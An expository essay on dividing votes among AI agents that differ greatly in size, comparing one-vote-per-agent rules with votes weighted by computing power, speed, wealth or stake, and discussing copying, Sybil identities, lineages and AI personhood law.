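# Dividing votes among AI agents of very different sizes: head-counts and economic weight

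## The question and the terms it needs

Every organisation that decides by vote has a rule for how many votes each member casts. Clubs and modern electorates usually give each person one vote. Business companies usually give one vote per share, so a shareholder with a thousand shares outvotes ninety-nine shareholders with ten each. People have long argued about both rules, but they could always assume that a voter was a person or an institution that people had set up, and that nobody could create ten thousand more voters within days.

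That assumption does not hold for AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose such agents were voting members of an organisation, and some owned or ran thousands of times more than others. One vote per agent would let anyone who can make copies win, while votes in proportion to wealth or computing power would let the largest few rule. There is no settled scheme for this case. The available evidence comes mostly from human organisations that have weighted votes by money, and the rest consists of proposals and results derived from stated models.

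### Why agents are a harder case than people

Human voters differ enormously in wealth, but each has one body, they all think at about the same pace, and a newborn can't vote for eighteen years. AI agents can differ by orders of magnitude in at least four ways: how many copies are running, how fast each copy runs, how much computing power they use, and how much wealth they control. The agents or their operators can also change all four, sometimes within minutes.

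In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines an extreme version, an economy of "ems", which are software models of particular human brains. An em can run at anything from a thousandth of human speed to a thousand times human speed, a million-to-one range, and the cost of running it rises roughly in proportion. It can change speed by changing hardware. Most of the work is done by short-lived copies that start with the workday and end with it, so a count at noon could give a very different electorate from a count at midnight. Hanson expected brain emulation to arrive while other kinds of AI were still less than halfway to human ability, which now looks unlikely. But software in general can be copied and run at different speeds, so these features of the example don't depend on emulation arriving first.

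Minds could differ in scale as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman consider artificial minds in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, discussed below, and in the companion paper *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. The companion paper covers a range from something insect-like, or even thermostat-like, to a single mind with more computational throughput than all living humans combined. Giving the smallest and largest of these one vote each would be odd, but so would giving the largest several billion votes.

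### Who raised it

The question first came up among people thinking about copied minds. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, posted *Ideas wanted* on the discussion forum LessWrong, asking which features of democracy could survive, and which should, once a person can be copied repeatedly. Readers soon raised the central difficulty. One asked whether an em running at ten times normal speed should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term of office would last it forty subjective years. Another answered that if ems can convert money into speed, this amounts to "more power to rich people".

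Hanson concludes that one vote per em works badly, and that votes weighted by speed look feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the mass production. They offer their propositions very tentatively and do not officially endorse them. In the companion paper, they write that if a society does neither, ordinary democratic principles would entitle fast-multiplying digital minds, as an enormous majority, to political control, including control over the system of property.

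All three works are mainly about whole societies in which humans and digital minds might live together. An organisation of AI agents is smaller and can choose whom to admit, but it faces the same choice of how to divide votes.

### Agents, instances and lineages

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and could be a member of an organisation. An *instance* is one running copy of an agent; an agent may have one instance or a million. A *lineage* is the set of all instances copied from the same original. Hanson calls a lineage a clan, and in his scenario most wages go to the thousand most productive clans. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts.

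An organisation has to decide which of these to register as members. Instances are the easiest to count, but also the easiest to multiply. The number of lineages is harder to inflate, but someone has to establish which AIs descend from which. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities collectively. They compare this to the way the law holds a person responsible for what they did years ago. Two instances of one AI may resemble each other more closely than a person resembles their younger self.

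*Size* means how much a member owns, earns, produces or runs, by whichever measure the organisation states. These measures can give different results, since an agent with large savings may run on very little hardware. A *head-count rule* gives every member one vote, whatever its size. Under *economic weighting*, a member's number of votes depends on an economic measure of its size.

### Five agents, two rules

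A member's *weight* is the number or share of votes it casts, and the *quota* is the total weight needed to pass a decision. A small example shows how much the choice of weights matters. Five agents together hold 100 units of computing power, and both rules require a simple majority.

| Agent | Units of computing power | Votes under the head-count rule | Votes in proportion to units |
|---|---|---|---|
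| A | 48 | 1 | 48 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Quota | | 3 | 51 |

Mathematicians write such a system as the quota followed by the weights, so the first rule is [3: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1] and the second is [51: 48, 30, 15, 5, 2].

Under the head-count rule, C, D and E form a majority and can bind A and B, though they hold 22 units to A and B's 78. If the vote is about how to use the pooled computing power, the owners of less than a quarter of it decide. Under proportional votes, A and D together win with 53 to the other three's 47. A and E would have exactly 50, one short of the quota. D's 5 votes are therefore as useful to A as B's 30, because either gets A past the quota. A member's *voting power*, meaning how often its vote changes the outcome, can differ greatly from its weight, and can be measured with indices.

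These five agents are close in size by the standards of Hanson's scenario, since the largest has only 24 times as much computing power as the smallest. Even so, A is very close to having a majority on its own, and agents can buy computing power. If A adds five units while the others stay the same size, it holds 53 of 105, a majority.

*Splitting* is one member registering as several in order to gain votes, and *merging* is several registering as one. Splitting works under the head-count rule, where A would have five votes out of nine if it registered as five agents. It gains nothing under strictly proportional votes, because the five pieces still add up to 48. Members gain by merging when votes rise faster than size. If votes equalled the square of a member's units, for example, C and D would have 225 and 25 votes separately, 250 in all, but 400 as a single member with 20 units.

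### Voting for a principal and voting as a member

The table does not show whose votes these are. An agent may vote on behalf of a principal, much as a proxy does at a shareholders' meeting, or it may be a member in its own right, with a vote that nobody else is entitled to direct.

In the proxy case, the claim to a vote belongs to the principal, so the number of agents shouldn't matter. A firm that sends a thousand agents to a meeting is still one firm. Human organisations have long faced the question of whether such a firm should have one vote or many, and their answers apply here too, although the organisation holding the vote has to find out which agents act for whom.

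Membership in an agent's own right is the newer case. Someone has to say what entitles the agent to a vote and whether its copies are entitled to their own. In software engineering, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) draw a similar but not identical distinction in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, between AI that acts on behalf of another entity and AI that takes an active part in achieving users' goals. They cover only the second kind and say that the first needs thorough analysis from a governance standpoint. Neither kind is a member in its own right, because even the second kind gets its goals from users.

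The two cases can also overlap. A company could train ten thousand agents to share its goals and then register them as independent members. Formally, each agent would vote on its own behalf, but the company would in effect have ten thousand votes without having to give any instructions.

### The legal position in 2026

No government is known to have given an AI system a vote in a public election. The detailed legal surveys cover only American states, so for other countries this claim is based on the lack of any reported case.

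Current US law does not recognise AI systems as legal persons with their own rights and duties, as AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Four states have ruled out AI personhood by statute: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024, and most recently Tennessee. The Tennessee bill, which excludes AI from the legal definition of "natural person", passed the two chambers by 26 to 6 and 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Missouri bill would define "person" to exclude any AI system, according to its official summary, Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*. A Kentucky legislator was preparing a similar bill in September, according to James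 (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Voters seem to agree, since 77% of American registered voters in a June poll wanted AI always treated as a tool, while 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, according to The Lion's *Poll* (2026).

These statutes matter less for voting than their number suggests. AI systems had no rights for them to remove, so their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. Personhood would not necessarily bring a vote either. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) count voting among the powers of natural persons, whereas a "juristic" person such as a corporation has only some of the same rights. A legislature could therefore ban AI voting and leave other questions about AI personhood open, as an article in AI Frontiers suggests. The suggestion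 responds to the worry that a single company could create very large numbers of digital "persons" with votes. The article also raises the possibility that taking part in elections might align agents with human norms of civic duty, but it offers no evidence for that.

The law also affects an agent's size, because an agent that cannot own property has no wealth of its own. Whatever it manages belongs to somebody else. If an American organisation weighted its agents' votes by wealth today, it would be weighting them by the wealth of the agents' principals.

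Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated, may complicate this. A draft bill there would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that an AI agent runs as manager, with no directors or employees required. The company could own property and make contracts in its own name, but its single member, roughly its owner, would still be a human or another company, according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that lawmakers could consider the bill when they return in January. If such a company bought shares in an ordinary one, its AI manager would presumably cast the votes that come with them. The agent would then be voting in proportion to money, although still on behalf of a principal.

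### Where agents already vote

AI agents already vote in some software systems. Liu and colleagues list "voting-based cooperation" among the 18 design patterns in their catalogue, which they drew from a review of 57 studies and from systems in use. In the version they describe, one agent drafts an answer to a user's request and then calls a vote on suggestions for improving it. Other agents each vote for the suggestion they judge best. The first agent uses the result to revise its draft, then replies to the user. Agents can send their votes as direct messages or through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. Either way, the system needs to manage the participating agents' identities so that people can trace and verify the votes afterwards.

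Liu and colleagues describe rules similar to both of those in the five-agent example. They say a developer can count heads, so that agents have equal rights, or weight votes according to the agents' roles. They also warn that particular agents may gain a majority of the decision rights and so be able to compromise the vote, but they report no measurement of how often this happens.

Their examples are small. In one, nine agents simulate a court and decide each case by the dominant vote. Another, ChatEval, uses either a majority vote or an average of scores. In a third, Yang and colleagues compared how human voters and agents built on the language models GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 chose among 24 urban projects. The humans' preferences were diverse, while the agents tended to choose alike. If that holds more widely, a hundred agents built on one model may contribute far fewer than a hundred independent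 opinions.

These systems are quite different from an organisation of agents with unequal holdings. Their voters own nothing, and the catalogue's example of unequal votes is weighting by role, with no mention of wealth or computing power. The developer also decides how many voters there are. In one of the listed systems, a single model generates many candidate answers and several agents choose the final one by majority vote. The repetition is not a concern there because one developer controls all the voters and only wants a better answer.

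## Counting heads when members can be copied

Giving every member one vote is the obvious rule to start with, and it would serve most organisations well. The reasons for it don't depend on the members being human.

### The case for one vote each

Members who are bound by a decision each have a reason to want an equal say in it. An organisation of AI agents would decide many things that have little to do with property, such as whom to admit and how to settle disputes. An agent with 2 units of computing power may have as much at stake in those decisions as one with 48.

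A stronger argument applies if some agents matter morally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest two principles of non-discrimination for digital minds, under which two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on silicon and the other on neurons, and even if they came into existence in different ways. If moral status entitles a being to a vote, then a copy has as good a claim to one as its original. The principles are less helpful for minds of very different capacity, since they compare only beings that function alike.

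Head-counts are also simple, because the organisation needs only a list of members. Nobody has to value an agent's assets, meter its hardware or decide whether savings should count as much as income, so nobody can gain votes by gaming those measurements.

Finally, the rule protects small members. Agent E holds 2 of the 100 units in the five-agent example. The other four agents can divide for and against a proposal in 16 ways. If each agent has one vote, E decides the outcome in the six where the others split evenly. When votes are proportional to computing power, E decides it in only one, where B, C and D are for and A is against. E also keeps its one vote in five as the others grow, even if A doubles its hardware.

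All this assumes that a member can't turn itself into several members.

### When every instance votes

Suppose the organisation gives one vote to every running instance, and each instance needs one unit of computing power. A can then run and register 48 instances, B 30, C 15, D 5 and E 2, for a total of 100 votes. The organisation still formally counts heads, but each agent has the same number of votes as it would if votes were weighted by computing power.

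Counting instances also rewards whoever can run the smallest qualifying instance. If A can run one on half a unit, it has 96 votes out of 148, a majority. Even E would have a majority, with 100 votes to everyone else's 98, if its instances needed only a fiftieth of a unit each.

| Agent | One vote per agent | One vote per instance, one unit each | A's instances need half a unit | E's instances need a fiftieth of a unit |
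|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 48 | 96 | 48 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| D | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 5 | 100 | 148 | 198 |
| Votes needed | 3 | 51 | 75 | 100 |

A member with *c* units of computing power, whose smallest qualifying instance needs *s* units, can register *c*/*s* voters. If *s* is the same for everyone, each member's share of the votes equals its share of the computing power. Every member has a reason to shrink its instances, because a smaller *s* gives it more votes. Once they have all done so by the same factor, the shares are back where they began and the voters are less capable. A minimum standard for voters would stop the shrinking, if the organisation could test for it, but votes would still follow computing power.

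A member's votes wouldn't have to follow the computing power it owns. D owns 5 units, but if it rented another 91 for the hour of the count, it would have 96 voters to the others' 95. A member also may not need enough hardware to run all its instances at once, because one machine can run many of them by giving each a little time in turn. The organisation would therefore have to decide how fast an instance must run to count as running, unless it weighted votes by speed.

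Operators can change an electorate by deleting voters as well as by adding them. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes how economic pressure could cause "obsolete" minds to be erased very often, since a fully formed copy of the newest version can immediately replace each one. An operator could replace dissenting members with loyal ones in the same way, without changing the head-count.

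The count also depends on how a developer packages the software. In *Agent Democracy Protocol*, the pseudonymous developer Tima_fey (2026) describes running one autonomous agent around the clock on a Mac Mini. The agent has 16 tools, a persistent memory and a scheduler, and it counts as one instance. If the developer had given each tool its own agent, the same computer could do much the same work but count as 16 instances.

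### Fake identities and real copies

A closely related problem in computer science is the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many identities in a system that counts identities, and so gains influence that the designers meant for many parties. Someone who votes fifty times in an online poll from fifty email accounts is carrying out a small Sybil attack.

A common defence is to make identities harder to create. On *Ideas.gd* (2026), a discussion forum for AI agents, an agent must solve a quick proof-of-work puzzle, which takes some computing effort, before it can post, comment and vote. That may be enough to keep spam off a forum. But members with more computing power can solve more puzzles, so using this rule in elections would be another way of weighting votes by computing power. It would also require little computing from an attacker, who solves the puzzle only once for each identity,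 whereas an extra instance uses hardware for as long as it runs.

The other defence is proof of distinct identity, which means checking that each registered voter is a different individual. A unique identifier is not enough. ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain platform, has the registry number agents in sequence. Each number comes with a token, and whoever owns the token owns the agent. The numbers distinguish one agent from another, but an owner with 48 agents would have 48 numbers. Owners can also transfer their agents, so an owner who faced a limit might move the surplus to other accounts before a vote.

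Copying is harder to deal with than an ordinary Sybil attack, because the copies are real. The fifty email accounts all belong to one person, whereas A's 48 instances run separately, and each could pass a test of being a distinct agent. Proof of distinct identity would stop A from registering one instance twice, but it wouldn't settle whether 48 instances should have 48 votes.

### Bostrom and Shulman's dilemma

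Bostrom and Shulman describe a choice between modifying one-person-one-vote democracy and regulating the mass production of minds. This choice arises only if copying is cheap, the copies are loyal and each copy has a vote.

The copies' loyalty makes this case different from a human baby boom. Parents have some influence on their children's politics, but no party could rely on winning an election by having its supporters raise more children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that to get loyal AI voters, it may be enough to copy a mind whose goals are "non-indexical", meaning that they don't refer to whoever holds them. A thousand copies with the goal "Get this policy adopted" would all work for the same policy, whereas copies with the goal "Make me rich" would each want the money for themselves. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that engineering and inspecting an AI's motives will eventually produce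 agents highly aligned with a principal.

Copies can help a cause win even if they aren't perfectly loyal. If each of *n* copies supports the cause with probability *p*, they add an average of *n*(2*p* − 1) votes to its margin. A thousand copies that support it only 60% of the time add 200 votes on average. Somebody with cheap copies and mediocre control over them can therefore win, so the dilemma could arise well before anyone knows how to build a perfectly reliable supporter.

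Bostrom and Shulman warn that this kind of reproduction, if unchecked, would let whatever multiplies fastest in the very short run override the values of existing governments and electorates. No electorate has yet tested this conclusion about incentives, but it requires few assumptions beyond cheap copying and some control over the copies' goals.

An organisation that can turn applicants away still faces the dilemma, because somebody has to decide which minds get a vote. A rule that admits only some copies is already a modified head-count.

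### Licensing the copies

One option in the dilemma is to regulate the creation of minds, which would preserve one vote per member. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* illustrates this option with a thought experiment in which people can make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would then probably restrict how fast anyone could reproduce. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or governments might issue permits under a quota.

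The bond is a poor fit for votes. If it were one unit of computing power per copy, the five agents could post bonds for 48, 30, 15, 5 and 2 copies, and votes would follow wealth again. A quota avoids this, but whoever sets it in effect fixes each member's share of the votes.

Both need enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman write that society would have to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. To limit the intrusion, they suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked. They also note that cryptography could make some things easier to hide than they are today.

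A voluntary organisation has an easier job in one respect, because it only needs to stop A's copies from registering, not stop A from making them. But A can present a copy as an unrelated agent, perhaps through a friendly firm in another country, and the organisation has no right to search that firm's computers. Punishing the copies may not help either. Bostrom and Shulman observe that legal penalties depend on individuals fearing them, and that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal would not. They suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the minds. A voting organisation could do this by suspending the whole lineage's votes when it catches one unlicensed member.

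### Dividing the original's vote

The other option is to change how much a copy's vote counts. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that whoever creates duplicates might have to share their own voting power with them. If A starts with one vote and makes 47 copies, each of the 48 instances gets 1/48 of a vote, and the five original agents and A's copies still have five votes in total. Copying then changes no result as long as the copies keep A's opinions, and any copy that changes its mind moves only 1/48 of a vote.

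Splitting one vote among an agent and its copies is the neatest remedy, and it removes the reward for copying. It depends on a trustworthy record of which instance was copied from which, and on choices about how to split the vote that matter more than they appear to. An organisation could divide the vote equally among all the instances in a lineage, or halve an instance's vote each time it makes a copy. Under halving, if A copies itself twice, the first copy ends up with half a vote, while A and the second copy have a quarter each.

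Deletion raises a worse problem. If a deleted copy's share of the vote goes to the remaining copies, each copy would gain from the deletion of the others. If the share lapses instead, A would lose part of its vote if an accident in its data centre or an attack by a rival destroyed some of its copies.

The largest gap concerns new minds that are not copies of anything. If they get a full vote, A's developer could easily get around the rule by training a new model with the same goals as A. If they get none, the original agents and their descendants keep all the votes.

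Whether it is fair to split one vote between an original and its copy depends partly on what a copy is. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* leaves open whether an exact copy is a new person or an additional instantiation of the same one. If it is the same person running twice, sharing one vote follows the ordinary rule of one vote per person. If the copy is a new person, that person starts life with half a vote and the original loses half of theirs.

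### Waiting periods and required differences

Some people who have discussed the problem would rather give each copy a full vote after a set waiting period, just as children have to wait before they can vote. By then the copy would have had its own experiences and might think differently from the original. The wait would also prevent the crudest trick, multiplying just before an election and merging again afterwards.

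The organisation would need reliable evidence of when each copy first ran, and it would have to decide whether to measure age in subjective or calendar time. Measuring subjective time favours members who can pay for speed, since a copy running at a thousand times human speed lives through eighteen years in less than a week. If the organisation used calendar time instead, it would admit copies that have barely run. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed lives through less than a week in eighteen years, and might reach voting age with hardly a thought that its original hadn't had.

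A waiting period only delays the problem. If the wait is a year, A can still register 48 voters by starting a year early. This may not cost A anything, since the copies can do paid work in the meantime. Waiting also doesn't guarantee that the copies become independent, because a developer can design them to stay the same. The rule would also exclude many honest voters. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that a continuation of current software practice could produce enormous numbers of minds that are psychologically mature but have very short lives. Most of them would not exist long enough to vote.

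Instead of setting a waiting period, an organisation could let a copy vote once it had diverged far enough from its original, but it would be hard to decide what to measure. A could give each copy a new favourite colour, a new writing style and a random set of memories while leaving its political goals alone, so that the copies looked different but still voted alike. Comparing the files that store a model's learned numbers has a similar problem, because a little extra training changes many of the numbers without necessarily changing the model's goals.

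If an organisation measured differences between agents by the opinions that bear on the vote, a copy could get a vote only by disagreeing with its original. Whoever set the required amount of disagreement would be deciding how part of the electorate votes, so the vote would have little advantage over settling the policy directly.

### Discounting voters who resemble each other

In a softer version without a cut-off, every agent may vote, but an agent that closely resembles other voters counts for less. In a simple model, each pair of voters has a similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), and each voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all voters, including itself. An agent unlike any other has a weight of 1. If A runs 48 identical instances, each has a weight of 1/48 and together they have one vote, as under vote division. This method doesn't require a record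 of which agents were copied from which.

In the model, A's voting weight also depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If *n* instances have a similarity of *s* to each other and none to anyone else, their combined weight is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*). This never exceeds 1/*s*, however many instances A runs. At a similarity of 0.5, A's 48 instances have just under two votes, and a million would still have fewer than two. At 0.1, the 48 instances have 8.4 votes, more than twice as many as the other four agents together. The discount therefore works well against simple copying, but A gains a great deal if it can make its copies look less alike, and random changes to unimportant traits may do that easily.

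The model also allows an attack that plain head-counting doesn't. If A builds nine agents that imitate B almost perfectly but vote as A wishes, B and its imitators get a tenth of a vote each, so A takes nine tenths of B's vote. Measuring similarity by voting records would expose the imitators, but it would also penalise unrelated members for agreeing with each other. A proposal that nearly everyone supported would then be backed mostly by discounted votes.

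There may be no fair way to set the discount for agents built on today's models. Two rival firms can build their agents on the same commercial model. Those agents would be nearly identical by any measure based on the underlying model, even though the firms they serve may want opposite things.

### One vote per lineage

The organisation could instead give each lineage a single vote. A's 48 instances would then decide among themselves how to cast it. This would fit Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that related instances might hold rights and responsibilities collectively. If A, B, C, D and E are separate lineages, there would again be five equal votes.

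Copying inside a lineage no longer harms outsiders, but it can still affect the other instances in the lineage. If A's instances choose their common vote by majority, one of them can take control of the lineage by running 49 more copies of itself. The copying problem therefore remains within the lineage, but this is some progress, since instances of a single lineage probably have more in common with each other than the organisation's members do.

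The boundaries between lineages are also unclear. Developers can continue training an existing model, combine two models into one, or train a new model on an old one's answers. An organisation would have to decide which of these produce a descendant and which produce something new. If it readily counted models as new, developers could easily gain extra votes, but a strict rule might force all the agents built on one popular model to share a vote, even if they worked for many rival firms.

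Even with a perfect definition of a lineage, members could still train new ones from scratch. Suppose it takes ten units of computing power a year to train a new lineage. A could use 40 of its units to train four. If nobody else did the same, A would have a majority, with five votes out of nine. Giving each lineage one vote means that creating a voter takes much more computing power, which may be all that an organisation needs, but the members with the most computing power can still create the most voters.

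### One vote per verified principal

When agents vote on someone else's behalf, counting those they represent is more natural than counting the agents. In the purest version, each citizen has one AI delegate, trained on that person's opinions, which votes on every proposal. The citizen decides how much freedom to give it and can step in at any time. Copying the delegate would not add votes, because the vote belongs to the person.

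A similar idea is being discussed for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on blockchains and usually decide by member votes. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in February 2026 that personal agents trained on their users' past actions should vote for them. He wanted to counter voter apathy and reduce dependence on large token holders. BeTrueCore, a rival project, agrees that these are problems but would have people vote for themselves and protect their votes with cryptography. Neither proposal alone would ensure that each person had only one agent or account.

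The Agent Democracy Protocol gives each agent one vote and tries to tie it to one owner through a cryptographic link. Tima_fey designed the protocol after an agent on a Mac Mini kept running out of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, partway through ambitious tasks. Agents would find each other, propose projects, vote on how to allocate resources, pool their tokens and carry out the work together.

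A rule that every agent has exactly one owner still allows one owner to have 48 agents and 48 votes. To prevent this, the system must also limit each owner to one voting agent and recognise when two names belong to the same owner. Tima_fey also says that governance is weighted by reputation, not wealth, but does not explain how that fits with one vote per agent. The announcement is a design sketch and does not report any use of the protocol by a group of agents.

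ClawGov, an open-source project that calls itself a democratic government for AI agents, has a working procedure for identifying owners. A bot registers and receives a code, which a human then posts on the social network X. Every verified bot joins the "House" and can propose bills and vote on them. The check's stated purpose is to make a human accountable for each bot. The post may help with that, but it is weak proof that bots have different owners, since one person can have several X accounts. ClawGov has an activity score to deter spam. It also lets bots delegate their votes to other bots, so a bot could collect extra votes openly as well.

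Stronger proof would require official documents, biometric checks or people vouching for one another. All of these mean giving up some privacy, and none of them stops a verified person from selling the use of their identity. Companies are even harder to count, because a firm that wants 48 votes can set up 48 subsidiaries. An organisation that admits companies would have to trace each one to its ultimate owners and decide what to do when two companies share some owners.

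For agents that act as proxies, one vote per principal is still the most promising of these remedies. It relies on telling one person or firm from another, which governments and banks already do with partial success, and it doesn't require anybody to judge how alike two minds are. It doesn't work for an agent that is a member in its own right, because such an agent has no principal to verify, and assigning it one would turn it into a proxy.

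Some organisations avoid the identity problem by not counting heads. A motion put to Sneed DAO in 2026 would entitle AI agents to take part in governance "on equal footing with human members" if they hold staked neurons, which are tokens locked up for voting. The motion came after Jmai, an AI agent, used such a stake to cast its first votes on the group's forum. Where votes depend on stakes, a thousand copies without tokens have no votes, and copies that divide one stake between them gain no voting power. Equal footing here means that each token is treated equally, so votes are weighted economically.

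### Thinking beings without a full vote

Besides their practical flaws, these remedies have a moral drawback if the agents matter morally. A copy can be as intelligent as its original and have as much to lose from a bad decision, yet get only 1/48 of a vote, a share in its lineage's vote, or no vote until it has waited long enough. Being a copy does not justify this smaller say, on the principle that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came into existence.

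Bostrom and Shulman reply that beings with equal moral status need not receive equal treatment in every respect. Doctors may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient over an older one because the younger patient will benefit more, without thinking that the older one matters less. Parents may favour their own children over strangers. They write that there could similarly be overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to deter the crime and contain its effects.

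*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* proposes testing such limits by asking whether people would accept them in the same circumstances. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, societies would probably change their constitutions so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". If that would be fair to humans, it may also be fair to digital minds, because the rule is based on the ability to copy oneself, not on what a mind is made of.

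The test is a good one, but some remedies do better on it than others. Dividing a vote equally across a lineage places part of the burden on the original, which chose to copy itself. Limiting only the copies places the whole burden on those who had no say in their own creation. Human law has moved away from penalising children for the circumstances of their birth, and many people would object to penalising an illegally made copy for the same reason. The paper urges caution here, noting that people once widely accepted comparable arguments for privilege and used them to justify the oppression of many human groups.

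Even if the copies agreed to have less power, that wouldn't settle whether they should have less. A developer could build minds that were content without a vote, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. A vote is partly a means of self-defence, so an organisation that withholds it from some members owes them another kind of protection, such as rights that no majority can remove.

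It is uncertain how strong the objection is for actual agents. Bostrom and Shulman say it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. If an agent has no interests of its own, reducing its vote wrongs nobody except perhaps its principal, and the organisation can choose among the remedies on practical grounds.

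## Economic measures that could set a member's votes

An organisation that weights votes economically has to choose what to measure, but it doesn't have to decide whether 48 copies of an agent are 48 members. The five-agent example uses computing power, but votes could also depend on what a member owns, earns, has paid into the organisation, or stands to gain or lose from the organisation's decisions. An agent can be large by one measure and tiny by another, and some measures are much easier to inflate than others.

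| Measure | Who can best check it | A cheap way to inflate it | Agents it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power or speed | Whoever meters the machines | Rent hardware for the day of the count | Agents that run fast or in many copies |
| Wealth or stake | The organisation, for a stake; nobody completely, for total wealth | Borrow assets and leave out the debt | Old agents, savers and early investors |
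| Income or output | Customers, auditors and tax offices | Sell back and forth between related agents | Agents whose work fetches a high price |
| Contributions paid | The organisation's treasurer | Pay in, then take the money back through a side contract | Agents with spare cash |
| Exposure to decisions | Nobody directly | Exaggerate the possible loss, or insure against it secretly | Agents that depend on the organisation |

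### Votes by speed

Hanson thinks weighting ems' votes by speed is feasible but would need intrusive monitoring.

He expects an em's running cost to stay roughly proportional to its speed from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. Suppose a member spends *b* on hardware, and running one em at human speed costs *k*. The member can run one em at *b*/*k* times human speed, or a hundred ems at a hundredth of that speed each. Either way the speeds add up to *b*/*k*, and so do the votes. The member gains no votes by making copies, or by slowing them down to fit more on the same machines, which would work if each instance had a vote. Votes by speed therefore track spending on hardware.

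In Hanson's economy of brain emulations, or "ems", the cost of renting hardware and paying for utilities would roughly track wages. He expects competition among copies to push almost all wages to within about a factor of four of that cost, so few ems could run much faster than their wages allowed. Wealth could still diverge from wages, because ems that live indefinitely can go on saving.

Giving ems votes in proportion to their speed would make the electorate very unequal. Hanson expects ems to cluster at speeds about eight times apart, with managers and programmers among the faster ones. A manager one step above its staff would have eight times as many votes as each of them, and a manager two steps above would have 64 times as many. A typical working em, running at a thousand times human speed, would have a thousand times as many votes as an ordinary human and a million times as many as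 a retired em running at a thousandth of human speed. Slow retirement costs little, but how long a retiree can expect to live depends on how long em civilisation stays stable, so retirees would have the most to fear from political upheaval and almost no say in preventing it.

There is no answer to the early objection that speed-weighting gives more power to the rich, since a member's votes are its hardware budget divided by a constant. The objection is a little weaker because a member must keep paying for speed to keep its votes, whereas a shareholder pays only once. Rich members also have other ways to buy influence, some of them probably cheaper than hardware.

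The monitoring has to be intrusive because speed changes so easily. An em can speed up for a while even without changing hardware, and Hanson expects ems to run faster at leisure than at work, so members could get more votes if speed were measured on a holiday rather than a working day. Basing votes on average speed over a hundred days would help, since a member that doubled its speed for one day would gain only 1%, but it would require monitoring speed on all hundred days.

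The organisation could make members prove their own speed and give no votes for uninspected machines. Members would then have no reason to hide hardware, unless they also paid taxes or dues on it. But they would have a reason to show the same machine to two inspectors, or to run pointless calculations and pass them off as a thinking mind. The organisation could catch members who showed a machine twice by testing every machine at the same moment. To catch fake minds, an inspector would have to look at what the machine was doing, which may mean looking at somebody's thoughts. The short-lived police copies that Hanson suggests could limit this intrusion in the same way as Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector.

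Speed is a worse measure for today's AI agents than for ems. Every em is a human brain in software, so a unit of speed costs about the same for all of them. AI agents run on models of very different sizes, and a small model can produce text much faster than a large one on the same chip. If members got votes in line with their words per second, they would switch to the smallest model that qualified.

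Counting arithmetic operations avoids this but penalises efficiency. If D rewrote its software to do the same work with half the operations, it would lose half its votes unless it found something else for the machines to do. The organisation would also need conversion rates between old and new chips, and members would lobby for the rates that suited their own hardware.

### Wealth and stake

A member's wealth is everything it owns, while its stake is only what it holds in the organisation. A stake is far easier to check. DAOs typically give one vote per token and decide by majority, as Strnad (2025) explains, and most let people trade those voting rights publicly. The blockchain already lists how many tokens each account holds, so checking a stake requires no physical inspection.

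However, the list doesn't show whether an account's owner has borrowed the tokens. An agent with no lasting interest in an organisation could borrow tokens an hour before a vote, help decide the organisation's future, and return them an hour after the vote. Locking up tokens, as Sneed DAO does, makes this more expensive, because the borrower has to pay interest for the whole lock-up period and risks the tokens losing value.

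Tradable stakes also let someone buy control. The book Plurality describes a "51% attack" on a company, in which somebody buys 51% of it and loots its assets at the expense of the other owners. If the shares sell for what the assets are worth, the attacker pays 51% of the assets' value to control all of them, and anything it extracts beyond that is profit. Software agents might complete the purchase in minutes.

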